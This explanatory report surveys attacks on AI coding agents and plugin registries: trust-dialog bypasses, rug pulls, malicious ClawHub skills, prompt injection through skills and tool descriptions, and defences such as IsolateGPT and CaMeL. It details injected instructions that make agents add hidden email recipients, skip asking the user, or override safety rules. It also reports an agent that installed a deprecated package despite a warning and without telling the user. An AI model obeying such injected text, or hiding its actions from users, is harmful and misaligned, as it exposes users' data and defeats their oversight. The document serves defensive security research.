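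An attacker could add an entry with a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. The colleague's copy of Cursor would run the new command without a prompt when it received the change, and again every time the colleague opened the project. This is a rug pull that changes a launch command instead of a tool description.

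According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some way to write files on the victim's computer. This mostly limits use of the flaw to insiders, people with stolen accounts and attackers who already have some access. Tenable, another security company, says attackers had not exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

Cursor 1.3 now asks for approval after any change to a configuration entry, even an added space. This works much like pinning a tool description. As Charikov and colleagues describe it, the fix covers only the entry itself. If the approved command starts a script stored in the project, an attacker might still change the script without changing the entry.

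The table lists the flaws in both assistants, with the date of the fix where the published accounts give no version number. The affected versions in the first and last rows come from Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) and Vulners' *CVE-2025-54136 Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*. Those for the spoofed folder come from OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026).

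| Flaw | Cause | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, project hooks | Trust dialog did not explain that hooks would run without another prompt | Before 1.0.87 | Clearer warning |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A project could approve its own MCP servers | Until 22 September 2025 | Servers wait for the user |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Requests containing the API key preceded the dialog | Until 28 December 2025 | Requests wait for the user |
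| Claude Code, startup commands | Hooks, a key script and Git commands ran before the dialog | Before 2.0.71 | Commands wait for the user |
| Claude Code, sandbox gap | A missing settings file had no protection | Before 2.1.2 | Patched in 2.1.2 |
| Claude Code, spoofed folder | A project could pose as a trusted folder | 2.1.63 up to, but not including, 2.1.84 | Patched in 2.1.84 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Approval covered only the entry's name | 1.2.4 and earlier | Any change needs new approval |

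### A marketplace plugin with a hook

An attacker can also get the user to install a malicious hook, which requires no bug in the trust dialog. Claude Code plugins can bundle hooks, skills, commands and MCP servers, and users install them from marketplaces that anyone can publish. PromptArmor's *Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins* demonstrates a malicious plugin that bypasses the user's approval and uses indirect prompt injection to send the user's files to an attacker. Red Hat (2026) identifies a malicious hook as part of this attack.

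PromptArmor's attack combines both routes into the agent. The injected text leads the model to request the harmful action, and the bypass suppresses the host's approval prompt, which a text-only attack would still trigger. The demonstration starts with a user who has installed the plugin, typically after finding it in a third-party registry that automatically lists public marketplaces. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often users install such plugins.

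Red Hat points out that the user approves only the installation, after which a plugin's parts can start one another. A skill can call a command, which can run a script, which can contact an MCP server. Each part has the user's full permissions. Red Hat also says that plugins have no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling one fetches the author's latest published version. A rug pull could therefore add a hook to a plugin that had none when the user reviewed it.

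Skills can also run code before the model receives them. Datadog Security Labs describes a Claude Code feature that runs commands embedded in a skill and adds their output to the instructions. Training the model to recognise malicious instructions therefore cannot stop these commands.

### Honest components with dangerous flaws

In the marketplace attack, the plugin's author is malicious. An honest author can also write a plugin with a flaw that lets someone else run code through it. One such component is mcp-remote, a small program that runs on the user's computer and connects hosts that support only local MCP servers to remote servers.

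The security company JFrog found that when mcp-remote connected to an untrusted remote server, the server could make it run operating-system commands on the user's machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it (Mitchell, 2025, *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems*). A user who chose a remote server to keep its code off their computer could have lost that protection by connecting through mcp-remote.

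The Puppeteer server has a flaw that an attacker can reach through the model. It was one of the example servers published with MCP, and it lets an agent control a web browser. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that researchers at Glow Labs found a way to make the server start any program in place of the browser. The attacker needs a successful prompt injection, which could come from a page that the agent visits:

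1. The developer approves the Puppeteer server for web browsing.
2. The agent receives text containing the injection.
3. The model requests a call that makes the server start a program of the attacker's choice.
4. The host allows the call under the permission that the developer gave for browsing.

The server becomes a confused deputy because it uses its ability to start a browser to run a program for the attacker. A rule that approves or blocks tools only by name cannot distinguish this from ordinary browsing. The host would have to check what the call will start, or limit which programs the server can run.

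Glow Labs reported the flaw, but the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it, so the original project will not release a patch. Help Net Security says nobody has yet seen an attacker use the flaw.

Developers may still end up with the server because coding agents install it for them. Glow Labs examined real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Because Glow Labs examined only these sessions, the figures do not show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted were downloaded more than 17.3 million times after July 2025, but that total can include repeated and automated installations.

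An agent may install a package even after receiving a warning. In one session, the agent looked up the package and received a notice that it was deprecated, but installed it anyway without telling the user.

The old packages are hard to remove because npm, the registry that distributes them, restricts removal of packages that people still use. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says hosts could refuse to install deprecated servers, but every host would have to do so. He also suggests using hooks. Security companies can already write one that checks an agent's command before it runs and blocks it from installing a deprecated server.

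## Malicious skills and servers in public registries

The vulnerabilities in mcp-remote and the Puppeteer server were mistakes that someone else could exploit, but public registries also distribute plugins built to do harm. Most of the evidence concerns skills, which anyone could publish in early 2026 with little or no review. A skill gives an attacker both the text route and the code route into the agent.

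### How each loading stage can redirect the agent

Anthropic uses a skill for PDF files to illustrate how skills load in stages. At startup the model receives one line stating that the skill extracts text and tables from PDFs. When the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the agent opens the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and follows it. The agent doesn't read a separate guide to filling in forms because the request doesn't involve a form.

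An attacker can use a malicious skill's **name and description** to get the model to choose it. Anthropic tells authors to state in the description when the model should use the skill, so a description that claims a wide range of tasks doesn't look suspicious. Both are also in the system prompt during unrelated tasks, where they could influence how the model uses other tools, as a poisoned MCP description does. Anthropic limits a skill's description to 1,024 characters, which gives the attacker less room than an MCP description does.

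The **instructions** have no such tight limit, and the model is supposed to follow them. This makes a skill harder to defend against than a web page. A host can tell the model to treat a page as data, but a skill is useless unless the model follows its instructions. The instructions can also refer to any tool the agent has. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that a malicious skill can direct the model to use tools or run code in ways that don't match the skill's stated purpose.

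Like other plugin code, a skill's scripts can steal files or mislead the model with a false result. What they can access depends on the host. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, while a skill run through Anthropic's API has no internet access.

An attack can also be split between the stages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes skills whose instructions have the agent prepare a file or setting that a script in the same skill later uses to carry out the attack. Neither half needs to look fully malicious on its own.

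### False setup steps on ClawHub

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. Users connect it to their email, calendars and chat accounts, and often let it run commands on their computers. They can add skills from its registry, ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company.

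Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit in which the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to one campaign.

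The skills imitated things that OpenClaw users might search for. More than a hundred offered tools for cryptocurrency wallets, and others promised to summarise YouTube videos or connect the agent to Gmail. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The attack typically went as follows:

1. The user installed a skill with detailed, professional-looking documentation. Antiy CERT found documents of 500 to 700 lines and thinks a language model probably wrote them.
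2. A section headed "Prerequisites" claimed that the skill would not work without a helper program.
3. For Windows, the section linked to a download on GitHub. For macOS, it linked to a page with a command to paste into the terminal.
4. The macOS command displayed an official-looking address while it fetched a script from the attacker's server. That script downloaded and started another program.
5. The program showed a false system message asking for the computer's password, collected the user's data and sent it to the attacker.

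Koi identified the macOS program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, SSH keys and documents, and it looks for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture passwords and API keys.

Six skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Three used a fake login tool instead of the helper program. Two let users search Polymarket, a prediction betting site. Their search code appeared to work, but the same function also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The last was presented as a weather assistant and read OpenClaw's credentials file, which included keys for paid AI services. An agent using the Polymarket or weather skills could call the right function for the user's request and still trigger the attack.

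### Whether the user or the agent ran the command

Published accounts of ClawHavoc disagree about who carried out the false setup steps. Antiy CERT says the attackers tricked people into copying the command or opening the download themselves, and avoided having OpenClaw do it. Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of skill as an attack on the agent, which treats the setup steps as ordinary guidance and installs the program. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also says the early skills instructed the agent.

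The same text could have worked through either the user or the agent, because SKILL.md is both documentation for the user and an instruction for the model, and an agent with command-line access can run a command it finds there. If the agent ran the command, the skill hijacked its control flow by adding a step that the user's task did not need, whereas if the user pasted it, the skill delivered a conventional fraud and the agent's control flow did not change. The reports establish what the skills contained and what the programs did, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people fell victim in each way.

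Approval prompts let a host interrupt its agent before it runs a command, but they don't cover commands the user types into a terminal.

### Why the counts differ

The counts of malicious skills on ClawHub cover different dates and different sets of skills:

| Source | Date | Skills covered | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February 2026 | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's history, including removed packages | 1,184 |
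| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700, as the registry grew | 824 |

Koi's total more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share fell from roughly 12% to 8% because the registry grew faster. Antiy CERT's figure is higher than Koi's later one because it includes packages that ClawHub had already deleted. It may also include uploads made after Koi's first audit. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, so a few people could have produced nearly all of them.

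SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, reported 472 malicious skills. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem* reports that the firm saw malicious skills spreading because the platform lacked proper vetting. SlowMist's figure falls between Koi's two totals, possibly because it counted between Koi's two dates or used a different test for malice. The figures should not be added together because the firms were largely counting the same campaign.

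Narrower definitions give much lower numbers. Guo and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate by Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads.

None of these figures measures the number of victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads in total, but one person may download several packages, and some downloads come from researchers. In August 2026, Zenity reported a campaign with 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, another registry, but one user or automated system can account for many installs.

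### 157 confirmed cases among 98,380 skills

A much larger study looked beyond ClawHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index public projects on GitHub. They wanted to separate deliberate attacks from careless code, which a search for suspicious text cannot do on its own. A script that reads an API key, for example, may need it for its work or may be stealing it. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

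1. A program searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address. A language model also read the instructions, because harmful directions can take many forms. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container holding fake credentials. They recorded its network connections, file access and system calls, with a limit of 60 seconds. In 762 cases, they saw at least one warning sign.
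3. Two researchers separately compared what each of the 762 had done with what its documentation said. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged this at least probable.

The researchers confirmed that 157 of the 762 candidates were malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers. The registries' maintainers removed all 157 malicious entries after the researchers reported them.

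This share is far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub, but the two figures measure different things. Koi audited a small registry the day after a mass upload, while Liu and colleagues covered two large indexes of GitHub projects and required evidence from running the skill.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. To check for missed attacks, they examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be nearly 80 more. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. The paper doesn't establish that all of those were malicious, and the true total depends heavily on how many were. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern never reached the container.

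### The commonest techniques

The 157 skills contained 632 separate flaws, an average of four each. These were the most frequent kinds, along with direct attempts to override the agent's rules:

| Technique | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Manipulate the agent's behaviour | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collect credentials | 112 | 17.7% |
| Send data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
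| Override instructions or safety rules | 39 | 6.2% |

The share of attacks aimed at the agent, and not only at the machine, depends on what is counted. Liu and colleagues class 33.1% of the flaws as attacks through instructions, or about 28% without the 35 cases of leaked data. Of the 157 skills, 24 (15%) tried to override the agent's instructions or safety rules, and eight of those also downloaded and ran outside code. Another 110 skills ran outside code without trying to override anything. Subtler manipulation was more widespread and often accompanied theft, for instance to keep the agent from warning the user.

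The skills that targeted the agent include clear cases of control-flow hijacking. One email skill instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. A Slack skill barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another skill, described as a way to make AI more truthful, contained five separate attempts to override the agent's instructions.

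A few skills changed the host's settings. One redirected all requests meant for Claude through the attacker's server to a different model. Another installed hooks to monitor every tool call and send the results elsewhere.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills and 58.5% of the flaws. Its skills each impersonated a different brand but shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. The table therefore partly describes one attacker's template. A registry could have caught the whole set with little effort by comparing new skills with one another.

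### Why most of the flaws were in the instructions

Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the flaws in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. In older package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, attackers often put harmful code in a script that runs during installation. Guo and colleagues show a skill with nearly the same remote-control code as a malicious Python package, but the skill's code ran when the agent used the skill, not at installation as the package's did.

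Installing a skill mostly means copying a folder, so there may be no installation script to attack. The agent reads the skill's instructions later and already has the means to carry them out. An attacker can therefore write an instruction to download something and rely on the agent or the user to follow it. Liu and colleagues compare the expertise this takes to that needed to write a phishing email. A malicious script in a skill still has to be started, usually by the skill's instructions.

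Many of the flaws in SKILL.md files were not prompt injections, since these files can contain commands and code as well as prose. The researchers found 532 flaws in SKILL.md files (84.2% of the total) but classed only 209 flaws, across all locations, as attacks through instructions. At least 323 of the flaws in SKILL.md must therefore be of other kinds, such as a command that downloads a program. A scanner that examines only script files would miss these too.

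### The right call with changed code

postmark-mcp was an MCP server, distributed through npm, that let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025, after a series of harmless versions, an update changed its code to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. This was a rug pull, but the update did not change the tool descriptions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a client. The model calls the postmark-mcp sending tool with the client's address, and the server adds a hidden recipient after it receives the call. The email skill in Liu and colleagues' study also added a hidden recipient, but it did so by making the model request one, so the attacker's address would appear in the tool call. The postmark-mcp call contains no sign of the extra recipient, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have sent the message.

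Under the definition used here, postmark-mcp did not hijack the agent's control flow, because the agent called the correct tools in the correct order with the correct arguments. The case shows the limit of what defences around the model can achieve. Pinning the tool's description would not have detected the change, but staying on the old version of the package would have kept out the new code.

*MalTool* catalogues what such code can do. It lists 13 behaviours under the three properties that security engineers usually try to protect:

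| Property | What the tool's code does |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Copies the agent's files or task data, and collects or misuses credentials |
| Integrity | Plants false records in the agent's memory, deletes data, or downloads further code |
| Availability | Uses up computing power, delays replies, or encrypts files |

Most of these do not change the agent's sequence of calls. The clearest exception is planting false records in the agent's memory, since the agent may read them in a later task and choose a different tool as a result. The tool's code can reach that memory because it inherits the agent's access to files.

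Attackers could have language models generate the code instead of writing it by hand. The researchers did this, using a second program to check that each tool did the intended harm and differed from earlier ones. With four commercial models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, the average cost per working tool ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 US cents. The researchers also inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools. Blocking exact copies of known malware is less useful to a registry when attackers can produce new variants this cheaply.

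### Scanning before installation

ClawHub responded to the first wave by manually removing skills and adding a reporting button, and it hides any skill that three users have reported. It then began screening skills with a scanner called ClawScan and with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked.

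Two of the skills reused the false prerequisite from ClawHavoc with a new server and a new data-stealing program. They appeared on 17 May, posing as assistants for TradingView, a market-charting site. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although researchers had described the same pattern in more than 300 skills three months earlier. A third skill had a file designed to keep scanners from fully examining its contents.

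The other two worked without malware, using tools and permissions the agent already had. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could redirect the agent's advice at any time by changing the list, without altering the installed skill. The last skill had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

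Unit 42 doesn't say how many malicious skills the scanners had stopped, so the five skills can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Guo and colleagues ran a more systematic test, comparing 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and sharing sites, and the researchers generated 3,214 by hiding known kinds of attack inside legitimate skills.

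The strongest skill detector found 98.4% of attacks that used malicious code, but far fewer of those that used prompt injection or took control of the agent. Scanners for ordinary software packages examined only the code, and prompt injection detectors examined only the instructions. Combining them did not help much, since neither checks whether the code does what the instructions say. Some tools that caught many attacks also flagged almost all the harmless skills. The worst gave false alarms on 3,979 of 4,000.

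The choice of test skills can make a scanner look much better than it is. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but came first when the researchers used only skills found in public. Its detection rate for malicious skills varied by as much as 66 percentage points between test sets. About 86% of the public examples used a false prerequisite, and two accounts had supplied 81% of them. A scanner could therefore score very well by recognising one campaign, even if it could not recognise a new attack.

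*MalTool* similarly reports that VirusTotal, two general source-code checkers and three scanners for agent tools all missed many malicious tools and wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Checking source code is also impossible when a tool runs on its author's server and the user never receives the code.

Koi offers a simpler check, a skill called Clawdex that looks up other skills in a database of known malicious ones before the user installs them. It would catch only the malicious skills Koi has already found, and it requires the user to trust one more skill. Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products for agents, but the deleted skills and the independent counts support their main findings.

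### Running a skill in a sandbox first

A registry can also run a skill in a sandbox and watch what it does, rather than guess the author's intentions from the text. Liu and colleagues' fake credentials show how this works. A harmless skill may read a key and use it for its stated purpose, but sending the key to an undocumented address is strong evidence that a skill is malicious.

On a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, pattern search combined with a sandbox had a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost every skill it flagged was malicious. By comparison, the pattern search alone had flagged about 27 skills in the full collection for each one the researchers eventually confirmed. But precision doesn't measure missed attacks, and the dormant triggers in the sample of unconfirmed skills suggest there could be many. A sandbox also records only what happens during the test, so an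 attacker may evade it by writing a skill that waits or checks where it is running.

A sandbox needs an agent that reads a skill's instructions to observe an attack made through them. Guo and colleagues had a real coding agent load each skill they generated, recorded its system calls and file changes, and used a language model to help judge whether the intended harm had occurred. The harm occurred in 94.5% of attempts with malicious code and 75.8% with prompt injection. A skill that fails to redirect the agent in one test may therefore succeed with another model or request, and a clean result is weaker evidence that instructions are safe than that code is safe.

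Some harmful skills make no suspicious system calls, so a sandbox test can miss them. The financial adviser skill would fetch a list of products and recommend some of them, as a legitimate skill might. A reviewer would have to notice that the links always paid the publisher. Even a thorough test covers only what the skill contained or fetched that day. Unit 42 therefore recommends that organisations also monitor a skill's network connections after installation and compare them with its documentation.

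## IsolateGPT: a separate process and context for each plugin

Scanning and vetting miss some malicious plugins, so a host application also needs to limit what an installed plugin can do. After studying the ChatGPT store, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner proposed separating plugins, and they then helped build an agent that does so. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes this agent, which gives each plugin its own process, language model instance and memory. Plugins can exchange data only through a trusted program, in fixed formats and with the user's consent.

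The idea comes from web browsers and phones. Chrome, for example, runs websites in separate processes to keep them from interfering with one another. An agent is harder to divide, because its plugins often need each other's results or something the user said earlier, and they communicate in ordinary language.

### The hub and the spokes

The trusted part of IsolateGPT is the hub. It contains a memory of the user's conversations, a language model called the planner, and an operator, which is a conventional program that routes messages. The operator contains no language model, so a prompt injection in a message cannot change where the operator sends it.

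Each plugin runs in a spoke with its own model, memory and operator. The spoke's model receives the plugin's description and a general list of functions that other plugins might offer, but not the other plugins' descriptions. The hub passes the model the user's request and any data it needs, with the user's permission. The operating system restricts each process, and a plugin can send network requests only to its own internet domain.

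When a spoke needs another plugin's help, the exchange works as follows:

1. The spoke asks the hub for a function, such as scheduling a meeting, without naming a plugin.
2. The hub finds a plugin that offers the function. It replies with the required formats for the request and the response, and a temporary identifier in place of the plugin's name.
3. The spoke sends a request in that format, and the hub relays it if the user consents.
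4. The second spoke checks the format, does the work and returns its response through the hub, again with the user's consent.

The operators discard any message in the wrong format. This check works well for a date or a whole number, but a free-text field can still contain an injection, so the user has to screen it. To help, the hub compares each request with the plan it made from the user's original query and adds a warning if the request wasn't in the plan. Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but IsolateGPT doesn't allow permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

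### Comparing two fares

Wu and colleagues tested the design with two ride-sharing plugins, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride was malicious and contained an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. A request to compare the two goes through IsolateGPT like this:

1. The user asks for the fares from both services for the same trip.
2. The hub's planner reads the descriptions of the installed plugins and selects Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Neither needs data from the other, so the hub does not let them interact.
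3. The hub opens an additional spoke that has a model but no plugin.
4. This empty spoke requests a fare from each plugin's spoke, through the hub.
5. Each plugin's model obtains its own fare and returns it.
6. The empty spoke compares the fares, and the hub passes the answer to the user.

Quick Ride's instruction reaches the model in Quick Ride's own spoke, but that model never handles Metro Hail's fare. The researchers also built VanillaGPT, a similar agent except that all plugins share one context. Its model followed the instruction and raised Metro Hail's fare by $10.

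Quick Ride could still falsify its own fare. Wu and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks within a single plugin, only to stop them from spreading.

### Attacks and accidents that isolation contains

In another test, an attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to steal a document from Google Drive and delete the evidence. VanillaGPT followed them, much as ChatGPT had followed those on Rehberger's web page in 2023. In IsolateGPT, the email still misled the model in the Gmail spoke, but that model could not reach Google Drive without the user's consent. Even a user who had permanently allowed the two plugins to work together would have had to approve the outgoing email.

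Separate contexts also prevent some accidental disclosures. A user gave a medical plugin details of a heart operation and asthma, then asked a travel plugin to book a flight. The travel plugin's description had a vague requirement for personal information, and VanillaGPT sent it the medical details. IsolateGPT first asked the user for permission to share the data. The user refused and had to enter the booking details by hand.

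VanillaGPT also mixed up the instructions of two benign plugins, one for writing fiction and one for diagnosing symptoms. It answered a question about fatigue and pain partly as a story, while IsolateGPT used only the diagnostic plugin. AMZPRO had caused a similar problem in ChatGPT by making it answer in English during unrelated tasks.

### Results on 1,598 attacks

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues took the attacks in InjecAgent, an existing prompt injection benchmark, and added 544 attempts to steal data from the agent's memory. Both systems used GPT-4. The table combines the paper's nine categories into three.

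| Attack | Cases | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of another plugin | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another plugin's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the agent's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. In IsolateGPT an attack needed the user's permission to succeed, so the researchers counted how often a permission request appeared. Even if users had approved every request, at most 7.6% of the attacks could have succeeded. The hub included a warning with each request, and the researchers assumed that users would refuse when warned, but did not test this with real users. The benchmark contains only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the hub would warn about legitimate requests.

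### Completed tasks and running time

Isolation did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed in tests from LangChain:

| Task | Queries | Correct answers in both systems | Average time, VanillaGPT | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plugin | 20 | 100% | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several plugins | 20 | 100% | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several plugins that share data | 21 | 95% | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |
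| No plugin | 42 | Scored by similarity | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |

On the tasks without a plugin, the two systems' answers were almost equally close to the expected text. But some of the tasks with plugins were very simple. In the first two rows, the agent only had to type a given string, using either one typing plugin or a separate plugin for each letter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may be more complicated.

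The IsolateGPT paper reports that isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries. This figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since 62 of the 103 queries used one plugin or none. With several plugins, the average time roughly doubled. The test granted all permissions automatically, so these times do not include waiting for a user to respond.

Most of the extra time went into planning and retrieving memories, which the hub and each spoke do separately. The researchers started every spoke from scratch, but a system in regular use could save time by keeping spokes open. They calculated on a tenth of the queries that IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

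### A false fare parser in the plan

Li, Cui and colleagues, who had studied malicious helper tools in LangChain and LlamaIndex, repeated the ride-fare task with an added tool, metro_hail_price_parser. Its description claimed that it took the fare from Metro Hail, calculated tax and tips, and returned the final price. In all ten runs of IsolateGPT with GPT-4o, the planner put the fake parser immediately after Metro Hail.

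The separate spokes could not prevent this, because the hub makes its plan before any spoke runs. Li, Cui and colleagues write the planning step as

p = Planner(s₀, D),

where p is the sequence of tools, s₀ is the user's request and D is the set of tool descriptions. The malicious description is part of D, so it can influence the plan even if its author never gains access to another plugin's context.

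Quick Ride had tried to change a fare that it had no reason to receive. The parser's description gives the parser a reason to receive Metro Hail's fare, so the hub treats the transfer as a normal part of the task. The parser can then return any price without needing the user's email or Quick Ride's fare, which it still can't access.

Wu and colleagues assumed that someone would vet plugin descriptions before the hub's planner used them. Vetting would help against a description with an obvious command to change another plugin's fare. But a reviewer might well approve the parser, since adding tax and a tip to a fare is a reasonable service. The paper's threat model also includes attackers who trick users into installing plugins from outside the official store, where there may be no review.

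### Why the user would probably consent

A consent prompt works best when the request doesn't fit the user's task. A user who asked for an email summary has good reason to refuse when the email plugin requests a private document. In the fare task, the user would see a price parser requesting a price. Refusing would seem to leave the calculation unfinished, and the prompt can't show whether the parser will falsify the result.

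The hub's warning probably wouldn't help either, because it appears when a request doesn't match the hub's plan, and here the parser is already in the plan. The format check would also miss a false price, since it is still a valid number. Wu and colleagues even suggest that spokes could check simple types, such as whole numbers, without involving the user.

Li, Cui and colleagues add that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue. In their ten runs, they measured where the planner put the tool but did not measure how often real users would have approved the exchange.

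### Reach and selection

Isolation limits the data and other plugins that a plugin can reach, but it doesn't control whether the agent selects that plugin. Once selected, a malicious plugin can misuse whatever the task legitimately gives it, even inside a perfect sandbox. Protecting selection alone would also be insufficient, because a plugin that the agent was right to choose could still read other plugins' data if they all shared one context.

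In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) demonstrated three further attacks on IsolateGPT. One manipulated the hub's planner through a plugin's description, while the other two used a malicious plugin's output to disrupt or take over the execution of a task. They conclude that IsolateGPT protects its planner if descriptions are trustworthy, but that malicious output can interfere with execution even then. They propose a competing system, which may have influenced their choice of comparison, but the fare-parser test independently supports their point about descriptions.

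### Later systems that also protect planning

Tool-Guard, the defence proposed in *Think Twice Before You Act*, isolates tool descriptions from one another during planning to prevent tool shadowing. In the paper's example, a user asks to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool says that the agent must first email the account details to an outside address. Tool-Guard would handle the request as follows:

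1. The planner starts with all the descriptions and proposes the email.
2. Before the call runs, Tool-Guard checks whether it fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool output. The email fails.
3. Tool-Guard moves the email tool to a separate list. The tool may be honest, so it remains available.
4. The planner runs twice, once with each list. With only the email tool's description, it has no reason to send anything. With the other descriptions, it can choose the transfer but not the email.

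According to the paper, Tool-Guard reduced the success rate of shadowing attacks to a negligible level in two benchmarks, and the agent still completed its normal tasks. The agent used about 1.5 times as many tokens as one with no defence.

The fare parser would be harder for Tool-Guard to stop. Calculating a final fare fits the user's request, and the parser's argument is Metro Hail's real output, so the call could pass both checks. Tool-Guard also separates only the tools' descriptions. The planner still works from one record of the task and, unlike in IsolateGPT, the tools do not get separate models.

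*SPA* (2026) comes closer to combining the two protections. Its agent checks a complete plan and then follows it exactly, so a tool's output cannot add a step. It can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access and a read-only file system. A separate model, which cannot call tools, processes untrusted text and receives only the current step's data. However, following the plan exactly does not help if the plan already includes a malicious tool.

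*ToolGuardian* (2026) tries to keep such tools out by vetting each one before the agent can use it, then authorising every call in the context of the task. A tool that works as described during vetting but returns false information later could still get through.

Developers have been slow to add even this basic separation to deployed agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied, so one tool's output could still influence the next tool's execution. Some separation occurred by accident when an agent summarised a long conversation and dropped part of a tool's output. The paper suggests running each skill in a fresh context with only the permissions it needs.

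## CaMeL and ACE: fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

IsolateGPT makes a plan before it runs any plugin, but it doesn't have to follow that plan. Li, Mallick and colleagues explain that the hub keeps only a list of the plugins the plan mentions. A language model in the hub then picks a plugin, reads its output and picks the next one, so a malicious output can still change the rest of the task.

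CaMeL and ACE, two designs from 2025, fix the agent's steps before it reads any outside data. A model turns the user's request into a short program, which conventional software then runs. An email that the agent opens partway through cannot add a step, because no model is choosing steps at that point. CaMeL's planning model also reads the descriptions of the installed tools, while ACE's reads only the user's request.

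### Two models and an interpreter in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor to CaMeL, describes the parts of the original:

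- The **privileged model** receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order, and which results to pass on to which call.
- The **quarantined model** extracts information from untrusted text, such as a date from an email. The program calls it like a function and gets back a structured value.
- The **interpreter** runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each value with a label that records where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
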